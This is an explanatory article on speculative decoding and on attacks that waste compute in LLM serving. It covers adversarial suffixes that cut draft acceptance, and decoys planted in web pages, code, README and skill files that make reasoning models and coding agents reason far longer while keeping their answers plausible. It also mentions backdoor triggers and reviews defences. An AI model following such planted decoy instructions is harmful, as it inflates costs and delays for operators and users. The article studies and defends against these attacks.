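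*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) developed the method in parallel. In the second paper, the method made a model with 70 billion parameters generate text 2 to 2.5 times as fast. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google uses the method for the AI Overviews in its search engine, and that the main programs for serving language models include it.

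### Draft, check, replace

The method pairs a large target model, whose text the user wants, with a small and fast draft model. They work in a repeating cycle:

1. The draft model writes a few tokens, say four, one after another.
2. The target model reads all four in a single pass. This gives its own probabilities for each of the four positions and for the position after them.
3. The software goes through the drafted tokens from left to right. It accepts each one with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the probability the target model gives that token and q is the probability the draft model gave it.
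4. At the first rejection, the software discards that token and all the drafted tokens after it. It draws a replacement from the tokens that the target model rates higher than the draft model does, in proportion to p − q.
5. If it accepts all four, it draws a fifth token from the target model's probabilities for the next position.

The cycle saves time because a large model takes about as long to score a short run of tokens as to produce one, as Chen and colleagues observed. The target model therefore adds one to five tokens to the text in about the time it would otherwise take to add one.

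Suppose only three tokens are possible at some position:

| Next token | Target model, p | Draft model, q | Chance of acceptance if drafted | Smaller of p and q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "all" | 0.5 | 0.7 | 71% | 0.5 |
| "the" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 100% | 0.2 |
| "your" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 |

The software can reject only "all", the one token to which the draft model gives a higher probability than the target model does. The draft model proposes "all" 70% of the time and the software rejects 2/7 of those proposals, so it rejects a token 20% of the time. It then picks "the" or "your" as the replacement with equal probability, because p exceeds q by 0.1 for both. So "the" appears with probability 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 and "your" with probability 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. These are the target model's probabilities, and the same calculation works for any p and q.

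The last column of the table adds up to 0.8, the overall chance that the software accepts a proposal. In general:

expected acceptance = Σ q(v) · min(1, p(v)/q(v)) = Σ min(p(v), q(v)) = 1 − TV(p, q)

The sums run over all tokens v. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q. It is 0 when the two models agree completely and 1 when they have no token in common. The last step holds because the smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the absolute difference between them. In the example, the differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so TV is 0.2.

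If the software always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), it accepts a drafted token only if the target model ranks that token first.

### How many tokens one pass yields

A drafted token saves work only if the software has also accepted every drafted token before it. If each of four tokens has the same chance a of acceptance, given that the earlier ones passed, the expected number of tokens per target pass is:

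E = 1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴

The 1 stands for the replacement or the extra fifth token, one of which every cycle produces. E is about 3.36 when a = 0.8 and about 1.65 when a = 0.4. Lowering a from 0.8 to 0.4 therefore roughly doubles the number of target model passes needed to produce the same 1,000-token text, from about 297 to about 606.

The mean accepted length is the average number of tokens produced per pass of the target model. It falls to its minimum of 1 when the software rejects the first drafted token every time.

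Drafting also takes time. If each run of the draft model takes a fraction c of the time of a target pass, a cycle with four drafted tokens takes as long as 1 + 4c target passes, and the speed-up over ordinary generation is E / (1 + 4c). With c = 0.05, the speed-up falls from 2.80 times at 80% acceptance to 1.37 times at 40%. If acceptance falls below about one in six, generation is slower than with the target model alone, because drafting takes more time than the few accepted tokens save.

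Real systems fit this pattern reasonably well. vLLM (2026), from the project behind a widely used open-source serving program, reports measurements for a DeepSeek model that drafts seven tokens at a time. The check accepted the first drafted token more than 70% of the time and the last less than 10%. With a constant acceptance rate of 70% per token, the last would be accepted 0.7⁷, or about 8%, of the time.

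### What the guarantee covers

People often describe speculative decoding as lossless because it provably gives the same probabilities as the target model working alone on the same prompt. An attacker who adds a suffix z to a prompt x changes the prompt, so the proof only guarantees that speculative decoding on x + z matches the target model working alone on x + z. The attack could still change the text, and only measurement can show whether the target model answers x + z the way it answered x.

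An attack that changes only the draft model's probabilities can slow generation and still be perfectly output-preserving. Suppose it leaves the target model's probabilities in the table at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 but changes the draft model's to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. By the acceptance formula, the overlap falls to 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. The target model now runs about twice as often, but the text has exactly the same probabilities as before.

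An attack that works through the target model can't do this. Write p′ and q′ for the two models' probabilities after the attack. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so at any given point in the text:

fall in acceptance ≤ TV(p, p′) + TV(q, q′)

If the draft model's probabilities stay the same, an attacker can cut the acceptance rate from 0.8 to 0.4 only by moving at least 40% of the target model's probability to other tokens. Over a few dozen tokens, this would almost certainly change the text. The attacker can also steer the target model into unusual text that the draft model predicts badly, but that also changes the text.

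Even without an attack, the guarantee holds only for exact versions of the method. To gain speed, some systems accept drafted tokens that the exact rule would reject. Zhang and colleagues tested six such relaxed rules on a pair of Qwen3 models. On average, the combined system kept 93% of the large model's advantage over the small one in mathematics, but only 78% of its advantage in resisting prompts designed to extract harmful answers. Software errors can also break the guarantee. *Batch speculative decoding Done right* (2025) found that two public programs that process several requests together produced corrupted outputs. Rounding causes smaller differences, and vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* lists it among the reasons that outputs may differ with and without the method.

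### Three searches for a suffix

Three attacks published in 2026 use white-box access to find a short string of tokens to add to a prompt, but their searches optimize for different objectives.

Mistletoe, the attack by Sun and colleagues from May, maximises the average surprisal of the drafted tokens under the target model:

maximise the average of −log p(drafted token), subject to a limit on the change in p

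These two aims conflict because the draft model usually proposes tokens that are already likely under the target model, and making them less likely tends to change the text. Sun and colleagues therefore calculate the direction in which the target model's drift grows fastest and remove the part of each search step that points that way. This keeps drift constant only for very small steps, and replacing a token is a large step, so they also check every candidate against the drift limit. They prepare a separate 20-token suffix for each prompt.

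Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding*, published in July, look for a single five-token suffix that works on many prompts. Their measure of damage is:

Σ q(v) · max( 0, log q(v) − log p(v) )

The search's score counts only tokens to which the draft model gives a higher probability than the target model does, since the acceptance rule never rejects the others. The score also includes a penalty for changes in the target model's probabilities. The search uses ten school math problems from the GSM8K collection.

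Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026), in *Speedbumps*, published in October, minimise the expected number of accepted tokens directly. With aᵢ as the estimated acceptance of the i-th drafted token:

minimise a₁ + a₁a₂ + a₁a₂a₃ + …

The attack has two versions. Speedbump-P sets aᵢ to the target model's probability for the drafted token, and Speedbump-D sets it to the overlap between the two models' probabilities. The main results use no penalty for changing the text, because Jones and colleagues assume that an attacker who wants to raise costs doesn't need to care about quality. They prepare one 20-token suffix per task and place it inside the material to be processed, for example at the end of a news article that a service will summarise. The article's publisher could therefore carry out the attack without sending a prompt.

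### Damage and output side by side

Jones and colleagues tested seven systems that produce drafts in different ways. One uses a separate small model, Medusa and Hydra attach small prediction heads to the target model, three versions of EAGLE draft from the target model's hidden states, and the last system copies matching passages from the prompt. Under greedy decoding, Speedbump-P cut the speed-up by an average of 18.0% on mathematics, 12.2% on programming and 36.8% on news summaries. The worst case was EAGLE-3 on summaries, where the target model ran 3.2 times as often per token.

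The table gives the mean accepted length and a measure of the output for some of the main tests. ROUGE-L measures how much a summary overlaps with a human-written one, up to a maximum of 100.

| Attack | Drafting system and task | Tokens per target pass, clean → attacked | Output, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | EAGLE-3, mathematics | 5.95 → 2.79 | Perplexity 2.5 → 49.2 |
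| Wang and colleagues | Separate model, mathematics | 6.03 → 3.68 | Accuracy 82.1% → 80.2% |
| Same suffix | Separate model, programming | 5.89 → 3.97 | Programs that work 82.9% → 68.3% |
| Same suffix | Separate model, summaries | 2.54 → 2.03 | ROUGE-L 20.4 → 4.3 |
| Jones and colleagues, Speedbump-P | EAGLE-3, mathematics | 5.93 → 4.60 | Accuracy 26.5% → 17.6% |
| Speedbump-P | EAGLE-3, summaries | 5.68 → 1.77 | ROUGE-L 24.2 → 9.7 |
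| Speedbump-D | Separate model, mathematics | 2.38 → 2.04 | Accuracy 26.5% → 22.1% |
| Speedbump-D | Separate model, programming | 2.75 → 1.88 | Programs that work 14.7% → 11.8% |
| Speedbump-D | Separate model, summaries | 2.44 → 2.29 | ROUGE-L 24.3 → 23.9 |

Most of the large slowdowns come with large changes in the output. The clearest exception is Wang and colleagues' mathematics result, where the target model ran about 1.6 times as often but accuracy fell by only two percentage points. With two other exact checking rules, the same suffix caused a similar slowdown and accuracy did not change, staying at 82.5% with one rule and 83.3% with the other.

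Wang and colleagues print two attacked answers to a problem about selling eggs. Both reach the correct result, $18, but one opens with a stray fragment of program code and the other with an out-of-place instruction. A program that extracts the final number would mark both as correct, while a person would probably notice the odd opening. The suffix also preserved accuracy less well on other models. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a separate draft model, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 80.2%.

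### Which slowdown to believe

Mistletoe's reported speed-ups are hard to reconcile with its accepted lengths. Sun and colleagues report that Medusa runs 3.26 times as fast as ordinary generation with an accepted length of 2.48 tokens per target pass. Ordinary generation produces one token per pass, and drafting only adds time, so Medusa should be at most about 2.48 times as fast. They may have run ordinary generation on slower software.

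The same problem affects measurements of how much the attack slows generation. Across the paper's tests, the speed-up fell by about half, while the mean accepted length fell by 27% to 29%. For Medusa on mathematics, accepted length fell by only 8%, from 2.51 to 2.32, but the speed-up fell by 57%. Rejected drafts can't explain most of that loss. Accepted length is the safer measure because it doesn't depend on hardware or on the speed of the comparison system. A 28% fall in accepted length means the target model runs about 1.4 times as often per token.

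In Wang and colleagues' work, longer answers explain part of the delay. On programming tasks, the average time per answer rose from 13.1 to 31.8 seconds, or 2.4 times. Generation slowed from 80.5 to 55.9 tokens per second, which alone would make answers take only 1.44 times as long. The answers must therefore have been roughly 1.7 times as long. On mathematics, answers were only about 4% longer, so slower generation explains nearly all of the 62% increase in time.

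Jones and colleagues timed both kinds of generation in succession on the same processor, and the speed-ups they measured fell roughly in proportion to accepted length. As a matched control, they replaced the attack suffix with 20 random tokens. These changed the mean accepted length by at most 0.04 on mathematics and summaries, but lowered it by up to 0.31 on programming, where several of the attacks did no better than random text.

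### Can the attack be stealthy?

Sun and colleagues say that Mistletoe preserves output quality, but Jones and colleagues conclude that most of the slowdown comes from changing what the target model writes.

To test this, Jones and colleagues added a penalty for changes in the target model's probabilities and repeated the mathematics attack on four systems at three penalty strengths. In all but one case, the strongest penalty restored 70% to 93% of the lost accuracy and removed 66% to 95% of the reduction in accepted length.

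The exception was Speedbump-D, which still caused a reduction of 12% to 16% at every strength when used against the separate draft model. A separate draft model reads the suffix directly, so the suffix can mislead it without much effect on the target model. The draft components of Medusa, Hydra and EAGLE work from the target model's hidden states, so it is harder to disturb them without also disturbing the target model.

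This exception also fits the best result of Wang and colleagues, who used a separate draft model and a measure that depends on both models' probabilities. When they removed their penalty for changing the text, the mean accepted length fell only a little further, from 3.68 to 3.46, but accuracy dropped from 80.2% to 70.3%. In their set-up, preserving accuracy cost the attacker little. Against EAGLE-3, accuracy fell from 63.8% to 57.5% even with the penalty. (They report 0.908 accepted tokens per check for that test, which is below the minimum of 1 for mean accepted length, so the figure isn't comparable with the others.)

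The attacks also differ in how much control they give the attacker. A suffix made for one prompt only has to disrupt one answer, while a suffix made for a task has to work on prompts that the attacker has never seen. Jones and colleagues tried the scoring formulas of both earlier attacks within their own search, with one suffix per task and no penalty for changing the text. The figures are averages over three drafting systems on mathematics:

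| Scoring formula | Tokens per target pass | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.70 | |
| Mistletoe's formula | 3.56 | 4% |
| Formula of Wang and colleagues | 3.42 | 8% |
| Speedbump-P | 3.09 | 16% |
| Speedbump-D | 2.90 | 22% |

The older formulas use logarithms, so the search can improve its score by making an already unlikely token even less likely. Lowering a token's probability from 1% to 0.01% improves the score as much as lowering it from 100% to 1%, even though the software would already reject the token almost every time at 1%.

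This comparison shows that the new formula works better under the new conditions, but not that the original Mistletoe is weak. On EAGLE-2, with the same target model and problems, Sun and colleagues reduced accepted length from 4.91 to 3.25, while Mistletoe's formula inside Jones and colleagues' search reduced it only from 4.97 to 4.80. Most of that difference must come from the rest of Mistletoe's method, which creates a new suffix for every prompt, puts it at the very end of the prompt, and includes a step that limits drift. Jones and colleagues did not test these parts, so they have not ruled out that Mistletoe's method preserves the text better than their own penalty does.

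The position of the suffix also matters. Wang and colleagues put theirs after the marker that opens the model's own turn, so the model continues as if its answer began with the suffix. There, even a five-token suffix from a random search lowered accepted length by 17%, and accuracy fell from 82.1% to 70.1%. The 20 random tokens that Jones and colleagues placed inside a mathematics question had almost no effect on accepted length. An ordinary chat user usually can't write into the model's turn, and neither can someone who controls only a web page.

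Differences in how the studies measured quality explain the rest of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues measured perplexity and repetition but not task accuracy. Their own tests of Mistletoe's separate parts count against the claim that it preserves quality. A suffix chosen only to keep the target model's probabilities stable still raised perplexity from 2.5 to 213, so that part of the objective did not preserve quality on its own. The full attack raised perplexity much less, but it cut the repetition score from 0.181 to 0.011. Sun and colleagues treat less repetition as more natural text, but a sixteenfold change means that the model was writing something quite different. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy but not fluency, so a stray code fragment can go unrecorded. None of the three studies reports how many individual answers changed.

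Mistletoe's published figures therefore don't establish that it is stealthy. There is reasonable evidence that an attack on a separate draft model can slow generation with little change in accuracy on mathematics. But for drafting systems built into the target model, every large slowdown so far has come with a clear change in the output.

### Attacks that carry over to other systems

An attacker may not know which drafting system a company uses. Jones and colleagues tested suffixes prepared against the separate draft model on the six other systems with the same target model. On mathematics, the transferred Speedbump-P suffixes lowered accepted length by an average of 1.20 tokens, compared with 0.73 for suffixes made for those systems. The transferred Speedbump-D suffixes changed it by at most 0.05 tokens on mathematics and summaries.

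The pattern reversed when the researchers switched the target model between 13 and 7 billion parameters. Speedbump-P kept only 12% to 43% of its effect. Speedbump-D kept nearly all of its effect on the separate draft model, which serves both target models.

The two versions evidently act on different parts of the system. Speedbump-P mostly changes what the target model writes, so any drafting system has to predict the altered text. Speedbump-D can make one particular draft model predict wrongly, and the effect is limited to that model.

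Mistletoe transfers well between drafting systems, which is another reason to doubt that it leaves the text unchanged. A suffix that Sun and colleagues made for EAGLE-3 cut Medusa's accepted length on mathematics from 2.51 to 1.67, while a suffix made for Medusa itself cut it only to 2.32. A change in the target model's text would explain this. But all the drafting systems in that test use the target model's hidden states, so a disturbance in those states could also have reduced accepted length for all of them without an equally large change in the text.

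All three attacks are limited because the attacker must know the target model. Many applications run well-known open models, whose weights an attacker can obtain. Against a closed model, the attacker would have to work from timing alone. Jones and colleagues suggest that an attacker might be able to infer how many tokens each cycle accepts from the uneven pace at which text arrives, but they have not tried this.

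### Detection and switching speculation off

Operators can detect these attacks from the number of accepted tokens, which the server already counts. NVIDIA's *Per-Request Speculative-Decoding Acceptance* describes a tool that records, for each request, the number of tokens drafted and accepted, the number of checks and the mean accepted length. The tool currently works only with vLLM, and the operator has to turn on reporting.

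Choosing an alarm threshold is harder because the normal number of tokens per pass varies by task. For the models Wang and colleagues used, clean summaries gave 2.54 tokens per pass and attacked mathematics gave 3.68, so any single threshold that caught the attack would also flag ordinary summaries. Operators would need a separate baseline for each kind of request. Hostile prompts can also reduce the speedup even when they were not designed to slow the system. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, exact speculative decoding with the Qwen3 pair ran 1.65 times as fast as ordinary generation on programming and 1.81 times as fast on mathematics, but only 1.05 times as fast on prompts meant to extract harmful answers.

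Filters that look for unnatural text in the prompt may catch some suffixes. But Wang and colleagues point out that a few odd tokens barely affect the average perplexity of a long prompt. An attacker can also add a term to the search that favours fluent text.

Once an operator suspects an attack, the simplest response is to let the target model generate the rest of the text alone. This limits the damage, since an attack on speculative decoding can only remove the speed-up and waste the time spent on drafts, but the attacker still gets most of the slowdown they wanted. Under random sampling, Speedbump-P reduced EAGLE-3 on summaries from 2.78 times the ordinary speed to 0.96 times. Switching speculation off would raise that only to the ordinary speed. If the operator switches it off for the whole server and not just the suspicious request, one attacker could take the speed-up away from every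 customer.

NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM serving program currently has no way to turn speculation off dynamically, according to the *Speculative Decoding* page of its documentation. vLLM can adjust how many drafted tokens it checks. A small added component estimates each token's chance of passing the check, and vLLM picks the number of tokens that should produce the most text per unit of time, given how busy the processor is.

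This adjustment matters most on busy servers. With one request at a time, checking a token that will be rejected takes almost no extra time. With 256 requests at once, drafted tokens take processor time from other customers' requests, so rejected drafts can slow down people who never received the hostile text. Jones and colleagues tested only one request at a time, so they could not measure this effect. Speculative decoding also gives a smaller speed-up on a busy server, so an attacker has less speed-up to remove. vLLM's adjustment should reduce the wasted work, but its developers tested it only on ordinary prompts. It also depends on a good estimate of which tokens will be accepted, and an attack that makes the draft model assign high probability to the wrong tokens might make that estimate wrong too.

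## How can a reasoning model be made to think far longer and still answer correctly?

Attacks on speculative decoding make each token take more computation. Other attacks make the model write more tokens instead. An ordinary language model puts the extra text in its answer, where the user can see it. A reasoning model first works out its answer in reasoning tokens, which many services hide. An attacker can therefore multiply the computation behind an answer while hardly changing the answer.

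### Why reasoning varies in length, and who pays

A reasoning model doesn't do a fixed amount of work per question. It writes one step after another, goes back when a check fails, and stops when it writes a marker that ends the reasoning. Hard problems usually lead to longer reasoning, but how hard people find a problem is a poor guide to how long the model will reason. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on several kinds of problem. Sudoku puzzles took 21,080 reasoning tokens on average, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Their explanation is that reasoning runs longest on tasks with many small steps that the model can check one by one, because each failed check sends it back to try again.

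Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as:

cost ≈ κ · (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

Here κ is the cost per token. The formula slightly understates the cost of long reasoning, because each new token takes longer to produce as the text before it grows.

Companies that sell access to a model usually charge developers by the token, including reasoning tokens. People who use the developer's chatbot often pay a flat fee or nothing, so the developer pays for the extra reasoning. If the company that runs the model also sells the subscription, it pays. Kumar and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic don't show users the raw reasoning, partly because it could distract them and partly because competitors could train on it. The number of tokens is easier to find out, since it appears in usage statistics and affects response time.

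### The OverThink attack

Kumar and colleagues attack applications that read outside material, such as a chatbot that looks up web pages. The attacker cannot change the user's question q or the model, but can edit a document z that the application will retrieve. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for an altered document z* that solves:

maximise E[ R(q, z*) ], subject to answer(q, z*) ≈ answer(q, z)

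R is the number of reasoning tokens, and E is the average over repeated runs, which differ by chance. The answer must also contain no sign that someone tampered with the document.

The attacker plants a decoy, a long problem unrelated to the user's question. The surrounding text gives the model a reason to solve the problem but leave little or no trace of the result in its answer. Safety filters have little to flag because the decoy contains no harmful request. To find decoys that trigger long reasoning, the attacker has a second language model write variations, counts the reasoning tokens each one triggers, and uses those with the highest counts as examples for the next round.

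The attack requires only black-box access to a model, which doesn't have to be the victim's. A decoy developed on OpenAI's o1 made DeepSeek-R1 reason 12 times as long, while one developed on DeepSeek-R1 itself made it reason 10.5 times as long.

Some decoys work in any document, while those that refer to the document's own subject are harder to remove without losing information the user needs. In images, the decoys are irrelevant details such as extra labels or an unusual art style. For coding agents, which write and run programs, Kumar and colleagues hid decoys in source code, README files describing a project, and skill files explaining how to do a certain kind of task.

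### How much longer, and how accurate

The paper's abstract gives increases of 13, 46 and 12 times on three collections of questions. FreshQA pairs factual questions with Wikipedia pages, SQuAD uses short passages, and MuSR has three tasks based on long stories. Each figure is the highest average for any one of the nine models tested. The medians and accuracy changes below are calculated from the results for all nine.

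| Test | Questions | Highest increase for one model | Median increase | Average change in accuracy | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 100 | 13× | 6× | −1.0 points | −4 to +5 |
| SQuAD | 100 | 46× | 27× | −1.2 points | −10 to +1 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 150 across the three tasks | 11× | 6× | −5.6 points | −14 to +8 |
| MuSR, object placement | | 12× | 6× | −1.3 points | −8 to +10 |
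| MuSR, team allocation | | 7× | 5× | −1.8 points | −10 to +8 |

SQuAD has the largest multiples mainly because its questions normally need little reasoning. The attack took o1 from about 160 tokens to 7,440 on SQuAD, and from 570 to 7,150 on FreshQA. Its total under attack stayed between 7,150 and 7,710 tokens on all five tests. The decoy evidently adds roughly the same amount of work whatever the question, so added tokens measure the damage better than the multiple does.

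Accuracy fell in 30 of the 45 combinations of model and test, rose in 9 and stayed the same in 6. On average, it fell by about two percentage points. With so few questions per test, most of the individual changes could be due to chance, but the uneven split suggests a small real loss. Kumar and colleagues do not report how many answers changed, and the number could be higher than the accuracy figures suggest.

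They also compared OverThink with rival attacks on o1, using a smaller sample of up to 50 FreshQA questions:

| Attack | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Contextual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 920 | 100% | 100% |
| OverThink | 13,500 | 100% | 100% |
| CatAttack | 1,610 | 80% | 50% |
| ReasoningBomb | 1,100 | 80% | 50% |
| Automatic prompt optimisation | 590 | 60% | 100% |

Contextual correctness measures how well an answer stays on the user's question. OverThink clearly does best on this measure, but its perfect accuracy comes from a small and apparently easy sample, since o1 scored only 91% without an attack in the larger FreshQA test. The comparison also favours OverThink because the other attacks were designed for different purposes. CatAttack adds an irrelevant remark to a question to cause wrong answers, and ReasoningBomb writes puzzles for the attacker to send directly.

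The strongest version of OverThink harms the answers more. On FreshQA, it raised GPT-5's reasoning from about 560 tokens to 15,500. Accuracy stayed at 86%, but contextual correctness fell to 90%. At $10 per million tokens, reasoning about one question would go from costing about half a cent to 15.5 cents. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rose from 550 tokens to 12,800, its accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, and its contextual correctness fell to 80%.

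Newer models are not more resistant. Under the simpler attack, Claude Fable 5 wrote 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

### Coding agents and images

The abstract also reports an increase of up to 17 times for coding agents, but the highest figure in the paper's table of results is 12.7. A single run can go much higher: in one published example, a request for a blackjack game, reasoning rose 45 times, from 215 to 9,693 tokens. The tests used 90 clean and 90 altered samples, 30 for each kind of file, with three automatic checks per task. Skill files had the largest effect:

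| Agent | Reasoning tokens, clean → attacked | Output tokens, clean → attacked | Checks passed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 186 → 795 (4.3×) | 2,657 → 9,929 | 100% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 225 → 622 (2.8×) | 2,495 → 10,545 | 100% |
| OpenCode with Kimi K2.6 | 722 → 9,175 (12.7×) | 182 → 389 | 100% |

For Codex and Claude Code, most of the increase is in output tokens, not reasoning. The agents wrote extra files to solve the decoy, so a developer watching them work could see them doing so. The finished programs may also have differed despite the perfect score on the checks. The planted text asked for a small change to the program, such as different colours, and checks of whether a program works may not detect that.

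*SkillBloat* (2026) describes a separate attack on skill files that aims to leave tasks looking complete. It reports that the best attacks multiplied total tokens by an average of 5.4 to 10.2, depending on the agent and model. The cost of one very simple task rose from $0.21 to $5.41.

The image attack was weaker. With 15 ordinary and 15 altered pictures, reasoning grew by a factor of 1.5 for Sonnet 5, 2.2 for GPT-5 and 2.7 for Kimi K2.6. The answers scored 0.82 or 0.83 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. Two runs on the same clean picture would probably also score below 1, so it is unclear how much of the difference the attack caused.

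### What the output measures can miss

Kumar and colleagues scored answers to questions in two ways. For claim accuracy, a language model splits the answer into separate claims and scores the answer 1 if any claim matches a known correct answer, and 0 otherwise. An answer that adds a false claim to a correct one can still score 1. For contextual correctness, a language model scores the answer 1 if it draws only on material relevant to the question, 0.5 if it mixes in the decoy, and 0 if it is only about the decoy. People then corrected any scoring errors they found.

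Neither measure requires the answer to stay the same. In one published example, an answer about an unidentified killer calls the case "a true enigma". The word "true" is the result of the decoy, but few readers would notice it in such an ordinary sentence, and the answer still scores 1 for contextual correctness. In another example, the word appears alone at the end of a correct answer about Mars, where it looks out of place.

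Decoys tied to a document's subject can also change the model's answer while keeping it correct. In one of them, the planted text supplies the sentence that the model is supposed to give as its answer. The attacker wrote the sentence, but it passes the accuracy check because it is true. The accuracy score doesn't measure whether the answer is identical to the one the model would otherwise have given.

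### Attacks that lengthen reasoning in other ways

In *CODE*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) plant documents that contradict themselves. Each states how many of several claims are true but gives evidence for a different number, so the model keeps trying to reconcile the two. On 200 questions from each of two datasets, five commercial models wrote 5.3 to 24.7 times as many reasoning tokens.

Under the attack, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 50% to 75% on one dataset and from 35% to 69% on the other, although Zhang and colleagues say that the attack leaves accuracy unaffected. At least a quarter of its answers on the first dataset and a third on the second must therefore have changed. A likely reason is that one of the planted claims contains the reference number, which would give the model the right answer along with the contradiction. Someone testing only for a fall in accuracy would find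 no problem.

In ReasoningBomb, the attacker sends the prompts, so there is no user's answer to preserve. Liu and colleagues train a language model to write short, natural-looking puzzles that make other models reason for six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary questions do. In their simulation, malicious requests made up 10% of the traffic but took 64.3% of the computing time, which roughly halved the number of ordinary requests the system could handle. Other customers wait longer, as they do when prompts crowd a model's experts, but their answers should otherwise be unaffected.

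*Inducing Overthink* (2026) changes the question by removing or contradicting its premises, which may also change the correct answer. OverThink avoids this problem because the extra reasoning it causes is about a different question.

Some other attacks come closer to preserving the output. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes one that made o3's responses more than 2.5 times as long while keeping their meaning and accuracy. It also describes DrainCode, which makes generated programs 3 to 10 times as long. Of the programs that passed their tests before the attack, 95% to 99% still pass, but the extra length is visible in the code. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoor attacks, in which the attacker trains a model to reason at length only when a secret trigger appears.

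### Defences and their costs

Kumar and colleagues tested defences on MuSR. Without an attack, the model used 540 reasoning tokens and answered 60% of the questions correctly.

| Defence | General decoy: tokens | General decoy: accuracy | Subject-specific decoy: tokens | Subject-specific decoy: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,710 | 100% | not reported | not reported |
| Three commercial or open detectors | unchanged | unchanged | not reported | not reported |
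| Filtering the document | 3,030 | 0% | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing the document | 250 | 50% | 820 | 40% |

The three detectors, Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard, flagged nothing. The filter is a language model that keeps only the parts of a document relevant to the question. It removed the information needed for the answer but left the general decoy working. It removed the subject-specific decoy but halved accuracy to 30%, though the paper's text gives 40%. Paraphrasing reduced accuracy less, and against the general decoy it brought the amount of reasoning below normal.

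These accuracy figures are weak evidence. An attack is unlikely to raise accuracy from 60% to 100%, and every percentage is a multiple of ten, which suggests a very small sample. The results also don't include filtering or paraphrasing of clean documents, so they can't show how much accuracy an operator would lose when there is no attack.

Asking the model to be brief helps only partly. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter on retrieved documents, a token limit stated in the prompt, and two instructions to be brief. With these defenses, DeepSeek-R1's 20.8-fold increase fell to between 5.3-fold and 14.6-fold, and GPT-5.1's 7.6-fold increase fell to between 2.1-fold and 4.1-fold. Kumar and colleagues found that lowering o1's reasoning effort setting also helped only partly. Tokens under attack fell from 10,180 at high effort to 4,940 at low effort, still 14 times the normal amount for low effort.

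A hard limit enforced by the software would cap the cost. But if the model reaches the limit while still working on the decoy, the attack may also damage the output, leaving the user to pay for an incomplete or empty answer.

Another option is to monitor the reasoning for work on unrelated problems, which Kumar and colleagues suggest but did not test. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) describes RADAR, which uses a model's attention patterns to detect uncontrolled reasoning and intervene. The paper evaluates both how well RADAR suppresses attacks and whether it keeps useful second thoughts. Keeping them matters because a defence that cuts all long reasoning would also worsen answers to hard but legitimate questions. Monitoring prompts is difficult too. On one model, a combined check of prompts and responses caught only 1.6% of Liu and colleagues' attacks.

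### How much reasoning models waste without an attacker

Reasoning models also write more than they need on ordinary questions, so a long response is not evidence of an attack. Researchers measure the excess by saving a model's full reasoning, cutting it off after each step, and making the model answer from what remains. This shows how early the model could have stopped.

In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) looked for the first point at which this forced answer matches the model's final answer. Across five models and five benchmarks, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after that point. Some of those tokens are still useful, because a model may reach an answer, abandon it and later return to it. Their method for stopping early saved 26.2% of tokens with no loss of average accuracy, which is perhaps a better guide to how much a system can safely remove.

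Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, instead looked for the point of highest accuracy. They generated 16 answers at each cut and calculated:

overthinking ratio = 1 − L(k\*) / L(n)

accuracy degradation = P(k\*) − P(n)

The ratio is the share of reasoning tokens that come after the earliest step with the highest measured accuracy, where accuracy is the share of correct answers when the reasoning is cut at that step. If accuracy peaks after 300 of 1,000 tokens, the ratio is 70%. Across six models and four groups of benchmarks, the average ratio was 64.3%, and accuracy fell by 9 percentage points between the best cut and the end.

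Both figures probably overstate the problem. With only 16 answers per cut, the highest measured accuracy is partly luck. Also, if a model never answers correctly at any cut, the formula as written sets k\* to zero and counts all of the reasoning as waste.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, distinguish verbose overthinking, where the answer stays right, from harmful overthinking, where the model reaches the right answer and then changes to a wrong one. Stopping the model early cut the verbose kind by up to half but did not reduce the harmful kind.

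Early stopping can also cut off useful reasoning. Min and colleagues tested a rule that stops the model when its confidence in its forced answer passes 95%. The answer was wrong at 44% of these stops. In 42% of those cases the model would have corrected itself if it had continued, so the rule prevented a correct answer at about one stop in five.

### Telling an attack from a habit

A high overthinking ratio cannot identify an attack. Guan and colleagues measured a ratio of 92% for one Qwen3 model on math problems without an attack. The ratio also differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two runs of the same model on the same question.

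An evaluator needs to run the same model on the same question at the same effort setting, several times with the suspect document and several times with a clean version. If there is no clean version, the evaluator can replace suspicious passages with ordinary text of the same length, which also checks whether the extra reasoning comes only from having more to read. The difference in average token counts estimates the document's effect, because the model's usual unnecessary reasoning affects both averages. An increase from 570 to 7,150 tokens would stand out after a few runs, but detecting Claude Code's 1.1-fold increase when the decoy was in source code would take many more.

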